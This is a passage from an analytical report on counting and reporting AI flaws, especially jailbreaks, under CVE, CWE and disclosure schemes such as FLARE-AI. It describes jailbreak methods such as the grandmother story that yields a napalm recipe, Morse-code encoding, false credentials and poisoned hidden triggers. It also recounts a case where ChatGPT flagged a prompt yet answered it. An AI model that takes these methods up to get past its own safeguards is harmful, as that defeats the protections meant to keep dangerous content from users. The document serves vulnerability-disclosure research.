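A flaw in one model may also exist in others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that researchers asked them where to report flaws affecting several developers. The researchers often had to fill in a separate form for each developer. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to many developers, government agencies and databases.

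Its definition of a flaw draws on earlier work, including the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre and others. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to part of CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but isn't limited to security. Because the policy can be implicit, a tester doesn't need to show that the model violates a commitment in its model card.

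Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including AVID's, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The number of fields on the forms ranged from seven for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for ATLAS. Developers said they needed to know a model's version and whether the reporter had used it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Without those details, it can be hard to tell whether two reports about Claude concern the same version, or even the same product.

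FLARE-AI requires six fields: the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. Steps for reproducing the problem and statistical evidence are optional. The DEF CON panel would have sent back many reports without this evidence, but FLARE-AI is meant to get reports to the right people, who can then ask for more.

The form sorts reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, according to whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously. Longpre and colleagues define hazards and vulnerabilities in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the term "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability". A flaw can also change type, as when somebody exploits a vulnerability for the first time and it becomes a security incident.

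One FLARE-AI report can become several records. For example, the sample report that Longpre and colleagues provide could go to both OpenAI and a public database of AI flaws. FLARE-AI gives each report an identifier, which would help recipients recognize copies of it, but not separate reports of the same flaw from two people. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central collection of reports, so it can't compare them, and recipients have to find the duplicates.

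*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that would route reports by tag. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. A center that received most of the reports could spot similar ones more easily, but it would still need a rule for merging them.

Suppose a tester finds that three models from different developers all recommend worse rooms to guests with foreign-sounding names, and demonstrates this in ten conversations with each model. Two of the developers promise equal treatment in their model cards, while the third model is a base model whose card contains no promises.

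| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 30 |
| AVID reports, if one covers several models, as for many jailbreaks | 1 |
| AVID reports, if each covers one model, as for scanner results | 3 |
| Flaws under Cattell and colleagues' proposal, if the evidence is sufficient | 2 |
| FLARE-AI reports | 1, sent to three developers |
| CVE IDs | 0 |

Even the number of affected models can be unclear. The sample FLARE-AI report is about a method for copying part of a model through its programming interface. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to the description, the reporter extracted data from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Counting affected models from the system field would give one, while counting from the description would give at least two.

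Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used the form to report flaws they had already found. These tests led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Security, bias and quality in one list

These wider units mix problems that have little in common. AVID's vulnerabilities include gender bias in a language model, attacks on malware detectors, and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. A security team can't use the total number of vulnerabilities to work out how many flaws it has to repair.

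Wider units also require more judgments about what counts as bad behavior. The DEF CON panel found that some outputs were illegal or taboo in one culture but acceptable or even celebrated in another. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable AI behavior, and that others may disagree with their choices. Two panels could therefore count different numbers of flaws from the same evidence. CNAs also disagree, but they seldom have to judge whether content is offensive.

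The reply is that narrower registries leave out many serious failures. Neither the lawyers who submitted invented cases nor the guests who got worse room recommendations were victims of an attack. A hotel choosing a model would still want to know about biased recommendations, whether or not they are a security problem. Company reporting programs have similar gaps. Google, for example, directs reports of violations of its content rules to channels outside its bug bounty.

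This is a good argument for recording such failures, but not for adding them all together. The database's breadth is manageable because AVID's domains already let users look at security and ethics separately. It is harder to deal with entries that vary in how much they cover. The security reports alone include a single path traversal flaw, a jailbreak tactic that works on several models, and 15 encoding tests of one model. A list of biased models, with one entry per model and the same test for each, would be easier to count.

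## Whether a jailbreak can be counted as an instance

AVID can file jailbreaks as reports without deciding how many flaws lie behind them, but a CNA would have to decide. A jailbreak is something an attacker types, like the string with the stray quotation marks in the booking form, so it corresponds to the exploit, not the vulnerability. Resilient Cyber's newsletter post *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* likewise describes jailbreaks as "the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation". A CNA would have to assign the CVE ID to whatever the jailbreak exploits.

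### The argument for a CVE ID

The best argument for assigning an ID starts from the end of CVE's definition, which describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy. It has four premises:

1. A chatbot is a product.
2. Its provider has a security policy that forbids certain answers, such as recipes for napalm.
3. A jailbreak gets the chatbot to give one of those answers, which violates the policy.
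4. A product has a vulnerability if it behaves in a way that lets someone violate a security policy.

If all four are true, any chatbot that people can jailbreak has a vulnerability. There are practical reasons to want this conclusion. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, Keller argues that without shared identifiers, findings about AI systems are scattered across blogs and advisories, and security teams struggle to spot duplicates.

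The first premise is mostly sound. CNAs can't refuse an ID just because a product uses AI, and they can assign IDs for hosted services. A downloadable model has a supplier, a name and usually a version, which is the information a CVE Record needs. A hosted chatbot may change without getting a new version number, but the CVE Program also accepts dates to identify what is affected (5.1.3). An ID would probably be most useful for downloadable models. CNAs should assign one when somebody other than the supplier has to act (4.2.2.2), and a company that runs its own copy of a model would have to replace it itself.

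### Content rules and security policies

The second premise is more doubtful. A security policy usually governs who may see, change or use something. For example, the hotels' guests may see their own bookings but not other people's. A ban on napalm recipes, however, applies to everyone and concerns what the product writes. The CVE Program lets the CNA judge whether somebody has violated a security policy (4.4).

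Refusal training protects the public from the user, who may be able to find the same recipe elsewhere, whereas a laptop that deletes its owner's data after several failed logins protects that data from a thief. The laptop example therefore may not support the premise, even though both are built-in defenses.

Some content rules look like access rules. In 2026 Anthropic published a list of requests that the safety classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 should block. (These classifiers are separate AI systems that check for dangerous uses.) The list includes exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do legitimately every day. Anthropic plans to block this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A jailbreak that unblocks it gives an unverified user an ability that Anthropic wants to reserve for trusted users. This resembles the CVE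 Program's first example of a security impact, "an increase in access for an attacker" (4.1.2).

At the other extreme, the hotel company might tell Booking's assistant never to recommend a competitor's hotel. A guest who gets around that instruction has broken a business rule, which hardly anyone would call a security policy. The ban on napalm recipes is somewhere in between. The second premise is therefore true of only some content rules, and two CNAs could disagree about which ones.

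The third premise follows from what a jailbreak is, but a single transcript may not establish it. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. In August 2024 Anthropic invited hackers to attack a safety system it hadn't yet released. It accepted only flaws that were repeatable and could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). One unrepeatable case of a model giving out credit card information would not have qualified. CVE's standard is lower, since a CNA needs only "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability (4.2.2.1).

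The fourth premise is true only if the part of CVE's definition after the semicolon offers a second way to qualify as a vulnerability. Otherwise a vulnerability must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and giving out a napalm recipe doesn't obviously harm any of them. The chatbot reveals nobody's data, alters nobody's bookings and keeps running. Calling the recipe confidential because the provider tries to withhold it would make every unwanted answer a leak.

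Rule 4.1.2 supports a broader reading, because the CVE Program's examples of a security impact include "another violation of security policy". A policy violation therefore seems enough by itself, if the policy is really about security. If so, the fourth premise is probably true, and the argument depends mostly on the second.

### Inherently imperfect protections

Even if all four premises are true, Rule 4.1.6 may exclude jailbreaks. Under this rule, CNAs should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Antivirus software, for example, can't recognize every malicious file, so someone who writes one that it misses has not found a vulnerability in it. The CVE Program mentions exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in a technique's implementation, such as an antivirus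 program skipping every file whose name begins with a space.

A classifier that checks prompts and answers is clearly a detection technique. Refusal training is harder to categorize. A model has to recognize a forbidden request to refuse it, which resembles detection, but refusing is also part of how the product behaves. A CNA could reasonably decide that the rule covers only the classifier.

Hardly anyone disputes that both protections are imperfect. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) quotes Google's view that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Resilient Cyber also treats jailbreaks as a problem nobody will ever fully solve.

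The more convincingly a provider argues that nobody can stop jailbreaks, the closer it comes to admitting that its protection is fundamentally ineffective. The CVE Program sets no threshold for ineffectiveness. If refusal training stops 99 of every 100 people who ask for a napalm recipe, and the other one knows a jailbreak, the protection seems imperfect but not ineffective. "Ineffective" would be a fairer description if anyone could copy a prompt from a website and have it work every time.

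Even then, the exception would not give each jailbreak its own ID. If refusal training is fundamentally ineffective, the flaw is in the training, so a chatbot that relies on it has one vulnerability, no matter how many jailbreaks people write.

The exception for specific vulnerabilities is easier to apply. In January 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a CISA-sponsored group that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note about a jailbreak of ChatGPT. CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak themselves and reported that, several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the prompt, marked it as a violation of the usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

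The detection apparently worked, but ChatGPT didn't act on the result. The organizers of the DEF CON trial created a similar fault by connecting OLMo to its filter incorrectly. OpenAI could presumably fix the fault in ChatGPT by withholding the answer whenever ChatGPT removes the prompt, and this would work for every wording the filter recognizes. A CNA could count such a fault as one vulnerability without deciding whether jailbreaks in general are eligible.

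Keller reports that CVE's AI working group made a similar distinction for prompt injection in its early conclusions. A prompt injection that only gets past detection is generally not eligible for a CVE ID, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions can be. If a jailbreak got Booking's assistant to reveal another guest's travel dates, the company could assign an ID for the assistant's access to those dates and fix that access.

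Someone who wants IDs for jailbreaks could cite two points in the rules. Rule 4.1.6 is only a recommendation, and under rule 4.4.3 a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an ID. But the CNA that decides first is usually the company that makes the chatbot, and it may reach a clear decision, in which case 4.4.3 wouldn't apply.

### What companies and CERT/CC do

In its policy for assigning CVE IDs to its own products, dated November 20, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels.

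That refusal may not be final. If someone has made a vulnerability public and the responsible CNA has announced in advance that it won't assign an ID, a Root (an organization that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists (4.2.1.2). If the Root decides that one does, it must tell another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A researcher with a public jailbreak of ChatGPT could therefore ask a Root to review the refusal.

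Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that the company's scope covers the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. That includes the Claude chatbot, so a flaw in Claude would be in scope, but it isn't clear from this whether Anthropic considers a jailbreak the kind of flaw that qualifies for a CVE ID.

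Anthropic's other policies suggest that it doesn't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The bug bounty policy it published in May 2026 puts jailbreaks out of scope and gives a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic also has a form for certain jailbreaks related to biological threats, and a program on the bug bounty site HackerOne for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks.

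Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often their policies put selected types in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
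| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaking comes from only 11 mentions, so one more company accepting or excluding jailbreaks would change it noticeably. The three companies that accepted them are about 1% of the sample. The categories also overlap, because many jailbreaks produce harmful output. A company could exclude jailbreaks as a method but accept a report about the harmful output that one produced.

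The companies gave different reasons for rejecting AI reports. Google noted that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", which is relevant to whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Meta excluded problems that testers can't reproduce consistently. OpenAI cited issues it could not fix directly. The lack of a direct fix may be a good reason not to pay a bounty, but it's a weak reason to refuse a CVE ID, because CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available (4.2.7). Piao and colleagues studied which reports companies accept, but a company may accept jailbreak reports without ever assigning a CVE ID to one.

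NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against counting a jailbreak as an instance. NVIDIA would assign an ID to a model only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the issue is specific enough to that model that an ID would help users identify and repair it. It thinks proposed IDs almost always fail both tests. When a jailbreak works, NVIDIA argues, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the application around it has failed to detect or limit the hostile prompt.

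The first answer isn't convincing. The booking program also ran exactly as its programmer wrote it, but it still had a vulnerability because the programmer never intended visitors to write database commands. Likewise, developers who train a model to refuse don't intend it to comply. NVIDIA also describes CVE's policy as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and doesn't discuss the part of the definition about violating a security policy.

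NVIDIA's second point is stronger. An ID showing only that a model can be jailbroken would give users no new information, because other models can be too. However, SQL injection is also extremely common, and CNAs still assign an ID to each case, which is useful because each faulty program needs its own fix. The problem with assigning IDs to jailbreaks may be that jailbreaks lack such a fix, regardless of how many models they affect.

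NVIDIA objects only to IDs for models. Its view therefore doesn't rule out an ID for ChatGPT, which is an application, although OpenAI also trains the model it runs on.

The gray area that NVIDIA recognizes, deliberate poisoning of a model's training data, could include some jailbreaks. If the poisoning gave the model a hidden trigger that made it drop its refusals, typing the trigger would be a jailbreak. It would exploit a single flaw that a CNA could count, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that companies can identify and replace with a clean copy. CNAs may also count products that someone has modified to become malicious (4.1.8).

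CERT/CC has gone further than these companies in treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In January 2025 it called the ChatGPT case a "jailbreak vulnerability" and reported that OpenAI had mitigated it. In April it published another note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but took the similarity as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". It reported that various companies had changed their services in response.

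Neither note has a CVE ID. In CERT/CC's data, the CVE ID field for the April note is empty, and the only identifier listed for the January note is CERT/CC's own.

CERT/CC also counted jailbreaks differently in the two notes. In January it made two entries for one jailbreak of one product, because the jailbreak worked both in the ordinary chat and through the search feature. In April it made one entry for each jailbreak, although the first affected eight services and the second seven.

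Even the number of affected services is uncertain. CERT/CC names DeepSeek under both jailbreaks, but its vendor table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" for one and "Unknown" for the other. DeepSeek had replied that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability, so it apparently wasn't denying that the jailbreak worked.

These positions could change. CNAs may decide that "sociotechnical and other changes over time" have created new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability (4.1.13). The CVE Program's examples include a change in attitudes toward protocols that send data unencrypted. If people come to agree about a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the program must consider whether to update its rules (4.4.4).

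### Counting 400 transcripts

Suppose CNAs accept jailbreaks as eligible. A tester writes one jailbreak method in five wordings and tries each wording with 20 forbidden requests on four chatbots, A, B, C and D. Every attempt succeeds, producing 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 transcripts. C and D come from different companies but run the same model, with the same weights. How many vulnerabilities do the transcripts show?

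| Unit | Total | What the total depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 400 | How much the tester tried |
| Wording and chatbot | 20 | Whether each wording exploits a different flaw |
| Product | 4 | Whether all the wordings exploit one flaw in each chatbot |
| Product, after merging shared code (4.2.13) | 3 | Whether weights count as code |
| Specification (4.2.14) | 1 | Whether anyone can build such a chatbot securely |

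Counting transcripts measures how much testing was done. With ten more requests, the total would be 600, and if the tester had also run every prompt ten times, it would be 6,000. CVE doesn't count successful attempts in other software, so it has no reason to count them here.

Counting each wording on each chatbot gives 5 × 4 = 20 vulnerabilities. This treats the 20 requests as repeated demonstrations of the same flaw. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* similarly defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that consistently gets past safety measures "across multiple harmful queries", which would include a wording that works on all 20 requests. But the total of 20 vulnerabilities is correct only if each wording exploits a different flaw. That could be true if, for example, one wording got past a chatbot's classifier and another got past its refusal training. It probably isn't true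 if the wordings differ only in style.

If all five wordings exploit the same flaw in a chatbot, there are four vulnerabilities, one for each product. The total falls to three if C and D are vulnerable because they share code, since a CNA must not assign more than one ID in that case. Weights are numbers produced by training, not written by a programmer, so they may not count as code under this rule. But they seem to play the same part here as the faulty image library did in the hotel company's three programs. C and D both contain them, and their supplier could repair them for both products.

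Suppose the company behind D had trained its copy further before releasing it. The CNA might then be unable to tell whether the flaw was in the part the two models still shared. A CNA that is uncertain should assign separate IDs, so the total would return to four.

Reaching a total of one takes two more assumptions. The rule about specifications covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. The four chatbots share a general design, in which a language model learns to refuse some requests and answer others. But that design isn't a product, and no standards body has written it down as a specification, so a CNA would have to interpret the rule broadly to cover it.

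The CNA would also have to conclude that nobody can use the design securely. Nobody has shown how to make a chatbot that is both generally useful and immune to jailbreaks, but a developer could keep dangerous material out of the training data, or sell a model that only translates menus. It isn't clear whether either of these would be a secure way of using the design or a different product.

If the CNA were unsure whether a secure way existed, it should assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation, which again gives three or four IDs. If it were sure that none existed, one ID would cover all four chatbots and probably every other chatbot of this design, including untested ones.

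### Retraining as a repair

Most of these totals depend on whether the five wordings exploit one flaw or several. CVE counts flaws separately if the developer could fix one without fixing the others, but for jailbreaks this test can give almost any answer. A developer could add a filter that blocks only one exact prompt on one chatbot. Combining the five wordings with the 20 requests gives 100 prompts, so across the four chatbots, a literal reading of the test gives 400 independently fixable vulnerabilities.

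A sensible CNA would reject this, just as it wouldn't count the surname and email fields separately if both used the same faulty routine. But a language model has no shared routine to fix, and the closest thing to a general repair is retraining it.

Suppose the developer of A trains it on the tester's transcripts until it refuses most of the prompts. Afterward, wordings 1, 2 and 3 fail on all 20 requests, wording 4 still works on six, and wording 5 works as well as before. These results might suggest one flaw behind wordings 1 to 3 and another behind wording 5, but with slightly different training examples, the new model might have resisted wordings 2, 3 and 5 instead, which would suggest different groups. Either training run might also make the model refuse harmless chemistry questions or make an old jailbreak work again.

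A programmer can often tell by reading the code whether two flaws can be fixed separately, but a model's developer may have to train the model to find out. Even then, the answer may hold only for that training run.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a prompt succeeded every time before retraining and now succeeds in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and would then report that the developer had fixed the flaw. Another tester using the same prompt on the same model might well report that the flaw was still there.

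A CNA that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID (4.2.12). For the 400 transcripts, this probably means three IDs, one each for A and B and one for the model that C and D share, or four if the CNA isn't sure that weights count as code. If jailbreaks were eligible, this would be the most defensible total, but it comes from a default for CNAs that know too little. When the hotel company was unsure about three fields in Booking, its engineers could look at the code and correct the count later, which the developer of A may have no way to do.

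The total could also grow with each repair, because a CNA may assign a new ID after an incomplete fix (4.2.8). If A's developer retrains it three times and some of the wordings still work after each attempt, A could have one ID or four.

Some repairs to an AI system are more like ordinary patches, especially if the flaw is in a classifier outside the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers who attacked its safeguards found weaknesses in early classifiers, which Anthropic patched. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just patching that exploit. A CNA could count the patched weaknesses much as it counts other bugs, but it would be much harder to say how many vulnerabilities the restructuring removed.

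Even in ordinary software, a broad fix can affect how many flaws are counted, as Anthropic's bug bounty policy shows. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It is also working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in its programming tool Claude Code. Until then, it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. This is reasonable for deciding whom to pay, but CVE IDs are assigned to vulnerabilities, not fixes. If a developer applied the same policy to jailbreaks while planning a general improvement to its safeguards, nearly every new jailbreak could be counted as a duplicate.

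Anthropic avoids the question of repairs in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published with the list of requests that Fable 5 should block. The scale rates a jailbreak technique from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the tester's 20 requests were all for help with cyberattacks, the five wordings would probably count as one technique, and the requests would be evidence of its breadth. Anthropic may raise the level if it has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon, so a jailbreak that nobody can fix still gets a rating.

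A jailbreak's level can change over time, though. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4j flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0, even though the model would be doing the same thing.

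## Whether jailbreaks can be counted as a class

A registry that can't count jailbreaks one by one could try counting them as a kind of weakness. CWE-89 covers every SQL injection, whatever the attacker types. An entry for jailbreaks would spare analysts from deciding whether five wordings exploit one flaw or several. CWE has no such entry, and MITRE's list of changes for version 5.0 shows no addition to the four AI-specific entries. Analysts therefore have to look for an existing entry that fits.

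### Four candidates

The grandmother story makes a good test case: a user types it into a chatbot, and the chatbot answers with a napalm recipe.

CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions. A chatbot fits this description if its developer puts safety rules before each user's message and a story in the message makes the model disregard them. MITRE's *CWE-1427* lists output that the model's designer would not have wanted, such as racial slurs, among the possible consequences, and many jailbreaks produce such output.

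CWE-1427 doesn't fit if someone downloads a model and types the story straight into it. The prompt contains only the user's words, so there are no developer's instructions to confuse them with. The story works by overcoming the model's training. CWE-1427 is also a subtype of command injection, which CWE defines in terms of "special elements" that change a command, like the stray quotation mark in the booking form, whereas the grandmother story is ordinary English. MITRE's four real-world examples are all flaws in software built around models, including an email analyzer and a library that writes database queries. In the entry's mapping notes, MITRE warns that jailbreaking may have a different root cause but doesn't suggest one.

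Spain's INCIBE used CWE-1427 anyway for Millie, a chatbot that users could lead away from its permitted topics. *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)*, from the security company PointGuard AI, describes instructions that seem to follow the rules but contain a hidden condition that triggers a forbidden answer. The company concludes that guardrails written into a prompt aren't enough. CWE-1427 is defensible if Millie's restrictions were in its prompt, but it would be wrong for a model that learned its restrictions in training.

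CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check a model's output against a security, content or privacy policy. A napalm recipe violates the content policy, and it reached the user, so the check must have been missing or too weak. The same reasoning applies to every successful jailbreak, and to bad answers that nobody tried to provoke, such as a slur in reply to an innocent question about train times. It doesn't explain why the model gave the answer. And a model that someone has downloaded and runs on its own has no surrounding program to check its output.

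MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages analysts from using the entry for real vulnerabilities, partly because people often misinterpret it. It also advises caution in using the entry for prompt injection, which it calls "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". Jailbreaking could be described the same way. Few CNAs have used the entry, and GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists only three vulnerabilities.

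CWE-1039 is the only one of the four whose description includes jailbreaks as an example. It covers products that automatically recognize complex input, such as images or speech, but don't properly handle input that someone has altered to fool them. In version 4.20, MITRE's *CWE-1039* gives the example of road signs altered to mislead self-driving cars, followed by prompts that "jailbreak" a chatbot. (It adds that these are "better known as prompt injection attacks", which merges the two attacks that Willison has tried to keep apart.)

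A safety classifier fits this description well. If it labels the grandmother story a harmless family memory, it has put the input in the wrong category. Refusal training fits less well, because a model may detect a forbidden request and comply anyway. When CERT/CC tested the ChatGPT jailbreak, the product marked the prompt as a violation and then answered it, so detection doesn't seem to have been the problem.

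CWE-1039 is a class with no base-level entries below it. MITRE allows analysts to use it after careful review and says it "might be the best available CWE". MITRE suspects that this part of the list lacks detail because few researchers have tried to classify such weaknesses. CVELogic's *CWE-1039* lists three CVE IDs under the entry. GCVE's *CWE-1039* includes a flaw that is unrelated to chatbots. It is in Snort, a program that Cisco's products use to detect attacks on networks.

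CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure, is the most general candidate. MITRE's *CWE-693* covers protections that are missing, insufficient or "ignored". An insufficient protection stops some attacks, perhaps the most common ones, but not everything it should. A protection is ignored when the product has it but the developer hasn't applied it everywhere. Refusal training that stops plain requests for napalm but not the grandmother story is clearly an insufficient protection. ChatGPT's failure to act on its own warning is closer to an ignored one.

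The description of CWE-693 fits jailbreaks better than any of the others, but it also fits many unrelated flaws. Its 25 direct children range from missing encryption to defects in semiconductors, and the only one specific to AI is CWE-1039. Because CWE-693 is a pillar, MITRE discourages analysts from using it and tells them to consider the entries below it, but many CNAs ignore the advice. GCVE's *CWE-693* lists 1,377 vulnerabilities, including a bypass of a safety check in a Ruby templating system, so the total gives no indication of how many jailbreaks there are.

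CWE-1039 is probably the best choice for the grandmother story, but it's correct only if the model or its filter failed to recognize the request. An analyst with only the transcript can't check that.

### Causes and successes

The four entries all fit badly because a CWE entry describes a mistake or an insecure condition in a product, while "jailbreak" describes what an attacker has achieved. Someone who steals the hotels' guest list, for example, may have used SQL injection, path traversal, or a page that should have required a password. An entry called "stolen guest list" would group all three, and programmers couldn't use it to work out what to repair.

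Jailbreaks can also succeed for different reasons, as these examples show.

| How the jailbreak works | What went wrong | Possible CWE entry |
|---|---|---|
| The request is in Morse code, which the model understands but the filter doesn't | The product filters the text before converting it to a standard form | CWE-180 |
| The request avoids every word on the filter's list of forbidden words | The list is incomplete | CWE-184 |
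| The user claims to be a nurse | The chatbot relaxes its rules because of a claim it can't check | CWE-807 |
| The request is part of a story about a grandmother | Unclear | CWE-1039, if the model didn't recognize the request |

The first three involve three different mistakes. Each mistake already has an entry that applies to all kinds of software, and each needs its own fix. A single class for jailbreaks would hide those differences.

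The fourth is harder because the cause is somewhere in the model's training. The developer may have used too few examples of forbidden requests inside stories. Or the model may have learned both to refuse dangerous requests and to play along with a user's fiction, and the second habit was stronger in this case. These would be different weaknesses. More examples might fix the first weakness, while the second might require changing what the training rewards. If retraining stops the story from working, that still doesn't show which explanation was right.

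In ordinary software, analysts can usually trace a failure back to its origin. Li and colleagues did this for the 1,359 vulnerabilities they collected, recording separately the stage where each defect arose and the stage where it did damage. If a program accepted a malformed answer from a model and later made a bad decision because of it, they attributed the vulnerability to the missing check on the answer. They had code, reports and, in many cases, fixes to read, but nobody can find a missing check by reading a model's billions of weights.

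The gap also exists outside AI. MITRE notes that nobody has comprehensively studied how protection mechanisms fail, and suspects they may have quite different weaknesses from the ones they are meant to guard against. If so, experience with injection flaws may not help much in classifying the failures of refusal training.

"SQL injection" is the name of an attack, but CWE's entry for it, CWE-89, is officially named "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", which describes the programmer's mistake. Using one name for both does little harm, because the attack works wherever a programmer has made that mistake and nowhere else. But nobody has identified a single mistake that is present wherever jailbreaks work.

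Some jailbreaks also depend on more than one failure. If a chatbot has both refusal training and a filter on its answers, a harmful answer reaches the user only when both fail. CWE would call this a composite, because repairing either protection would stop the attack. An analyst could record two weaknesses, one for the training and one for the filter, or ask MITRE for a new entry that covers the combination.

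### Insecure behavior without a known cause

MITRE's general view of AI weaknesses suggests that an analyst doesn't have to know what happened inside a model's weights to identify a weakness. CWE covers insecure behavior that comes from data as well as from code, so if a model predictably does something insecure, that behavior can be the weakness.

CWE-1434 is a precedent for counting jailbreaks as a class. It covers products whose settings make a generative model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. The example in MITRE's *CWE-1434* is a programming assistant whose developer raises the temperature from the default of 1 to 1.5, which makes it more likely to recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can guess the names it will invent and publish malicious packages under them. MITRE says nobody can work out the best temperature in advance, so the developer has to test different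 values. Even a very low setting leaves a small chance of an invented package.

CWE therefore already includes a weakness that shows up only as a rate of bad outputs, and no one has to explain how the model produced a particular package name. The precedent is limited because the entry also identifies a setting that the developer can change. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 is a definite repair, though an incomplete one. MITRE also acknowledges that CWE-1434 had no clear examples among CVE Records as of version 4.18. One reason may be that people report the harm without discovering the setting that caused it, especially if they can't see the product's code.

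An entry for jailbreaks in the same style might read: "The product refuses certain requests but complies when a user presents the same request in another form." This describes the product's behavior and doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. It covers the grandmother story whether the model failed to recognize the request or recognized it and complied anyway. It leaves out attacks that edit a model's weights, although ATLAS includes them in its jailbreak technique.

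I see no rule of CWE's that would prevent MITRE from adding such an entry.

A CWE entry for jailbreaks would probably have to be a broad one, a class like CWE-1039. A base-level entry should suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the mistake, but the known remedies for jailbreaks are general. For CWE-1039, MITRE recommends training on deceptive examples, combining several models, and passing uncertain cases to a human. Those measures apply to altered road signs as much as to jailbreaks.

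### What the count would show

If MITRE added that class, there would be one kind of jailbreak weakness. The count would stay at one even if testers found another thousand jailbreaks or developers made 99% of the known ones stop working. The curve for kinds of weakness would therefore be flat from the first day, whereas the curve for the hotel company's testers rose for five weeks before it went flat.

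MITRE could instead count the vulnerabilities in the class, as it does for its Top 25. But the most defensible way of counting jailbreak vulnerabilities gives about one per model. If nearly every model can be jailbroken, a rise in the count from 50 to 80 would mostly mean that companies had released 30 more models.

Splitting the class would produce larger numbers. Suppose a company has collected 300 prompts that work on its chatbot:

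- Splitting by method gives up to nine classes, if the company uses the nine strategies in the ATLAS entry. A request for a story in Morse code uses two of them, so adding up the nine totals would count it twice.
- Splitting by harm gives four classes if the prompts produce weapons recipes, help with cyberattacks, fraudulent letters and slurs. A company that separated chemical weapons from explosives would get five.
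- Splitting by method and harm together gives up to 36.
- Splitting by wording gives 300.

None of these totals is wrong, but none counts weaknesses. Methods are attack techniques, which ATLAS already lists, and harms are consequences. A count by method would also rise whenever someone gave an old technique a new name. Splitting jailbreaks by cause would produce the kind of classes CWE is meant to contain, but developers lack the information to do this.

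### The comparison with SQL injection

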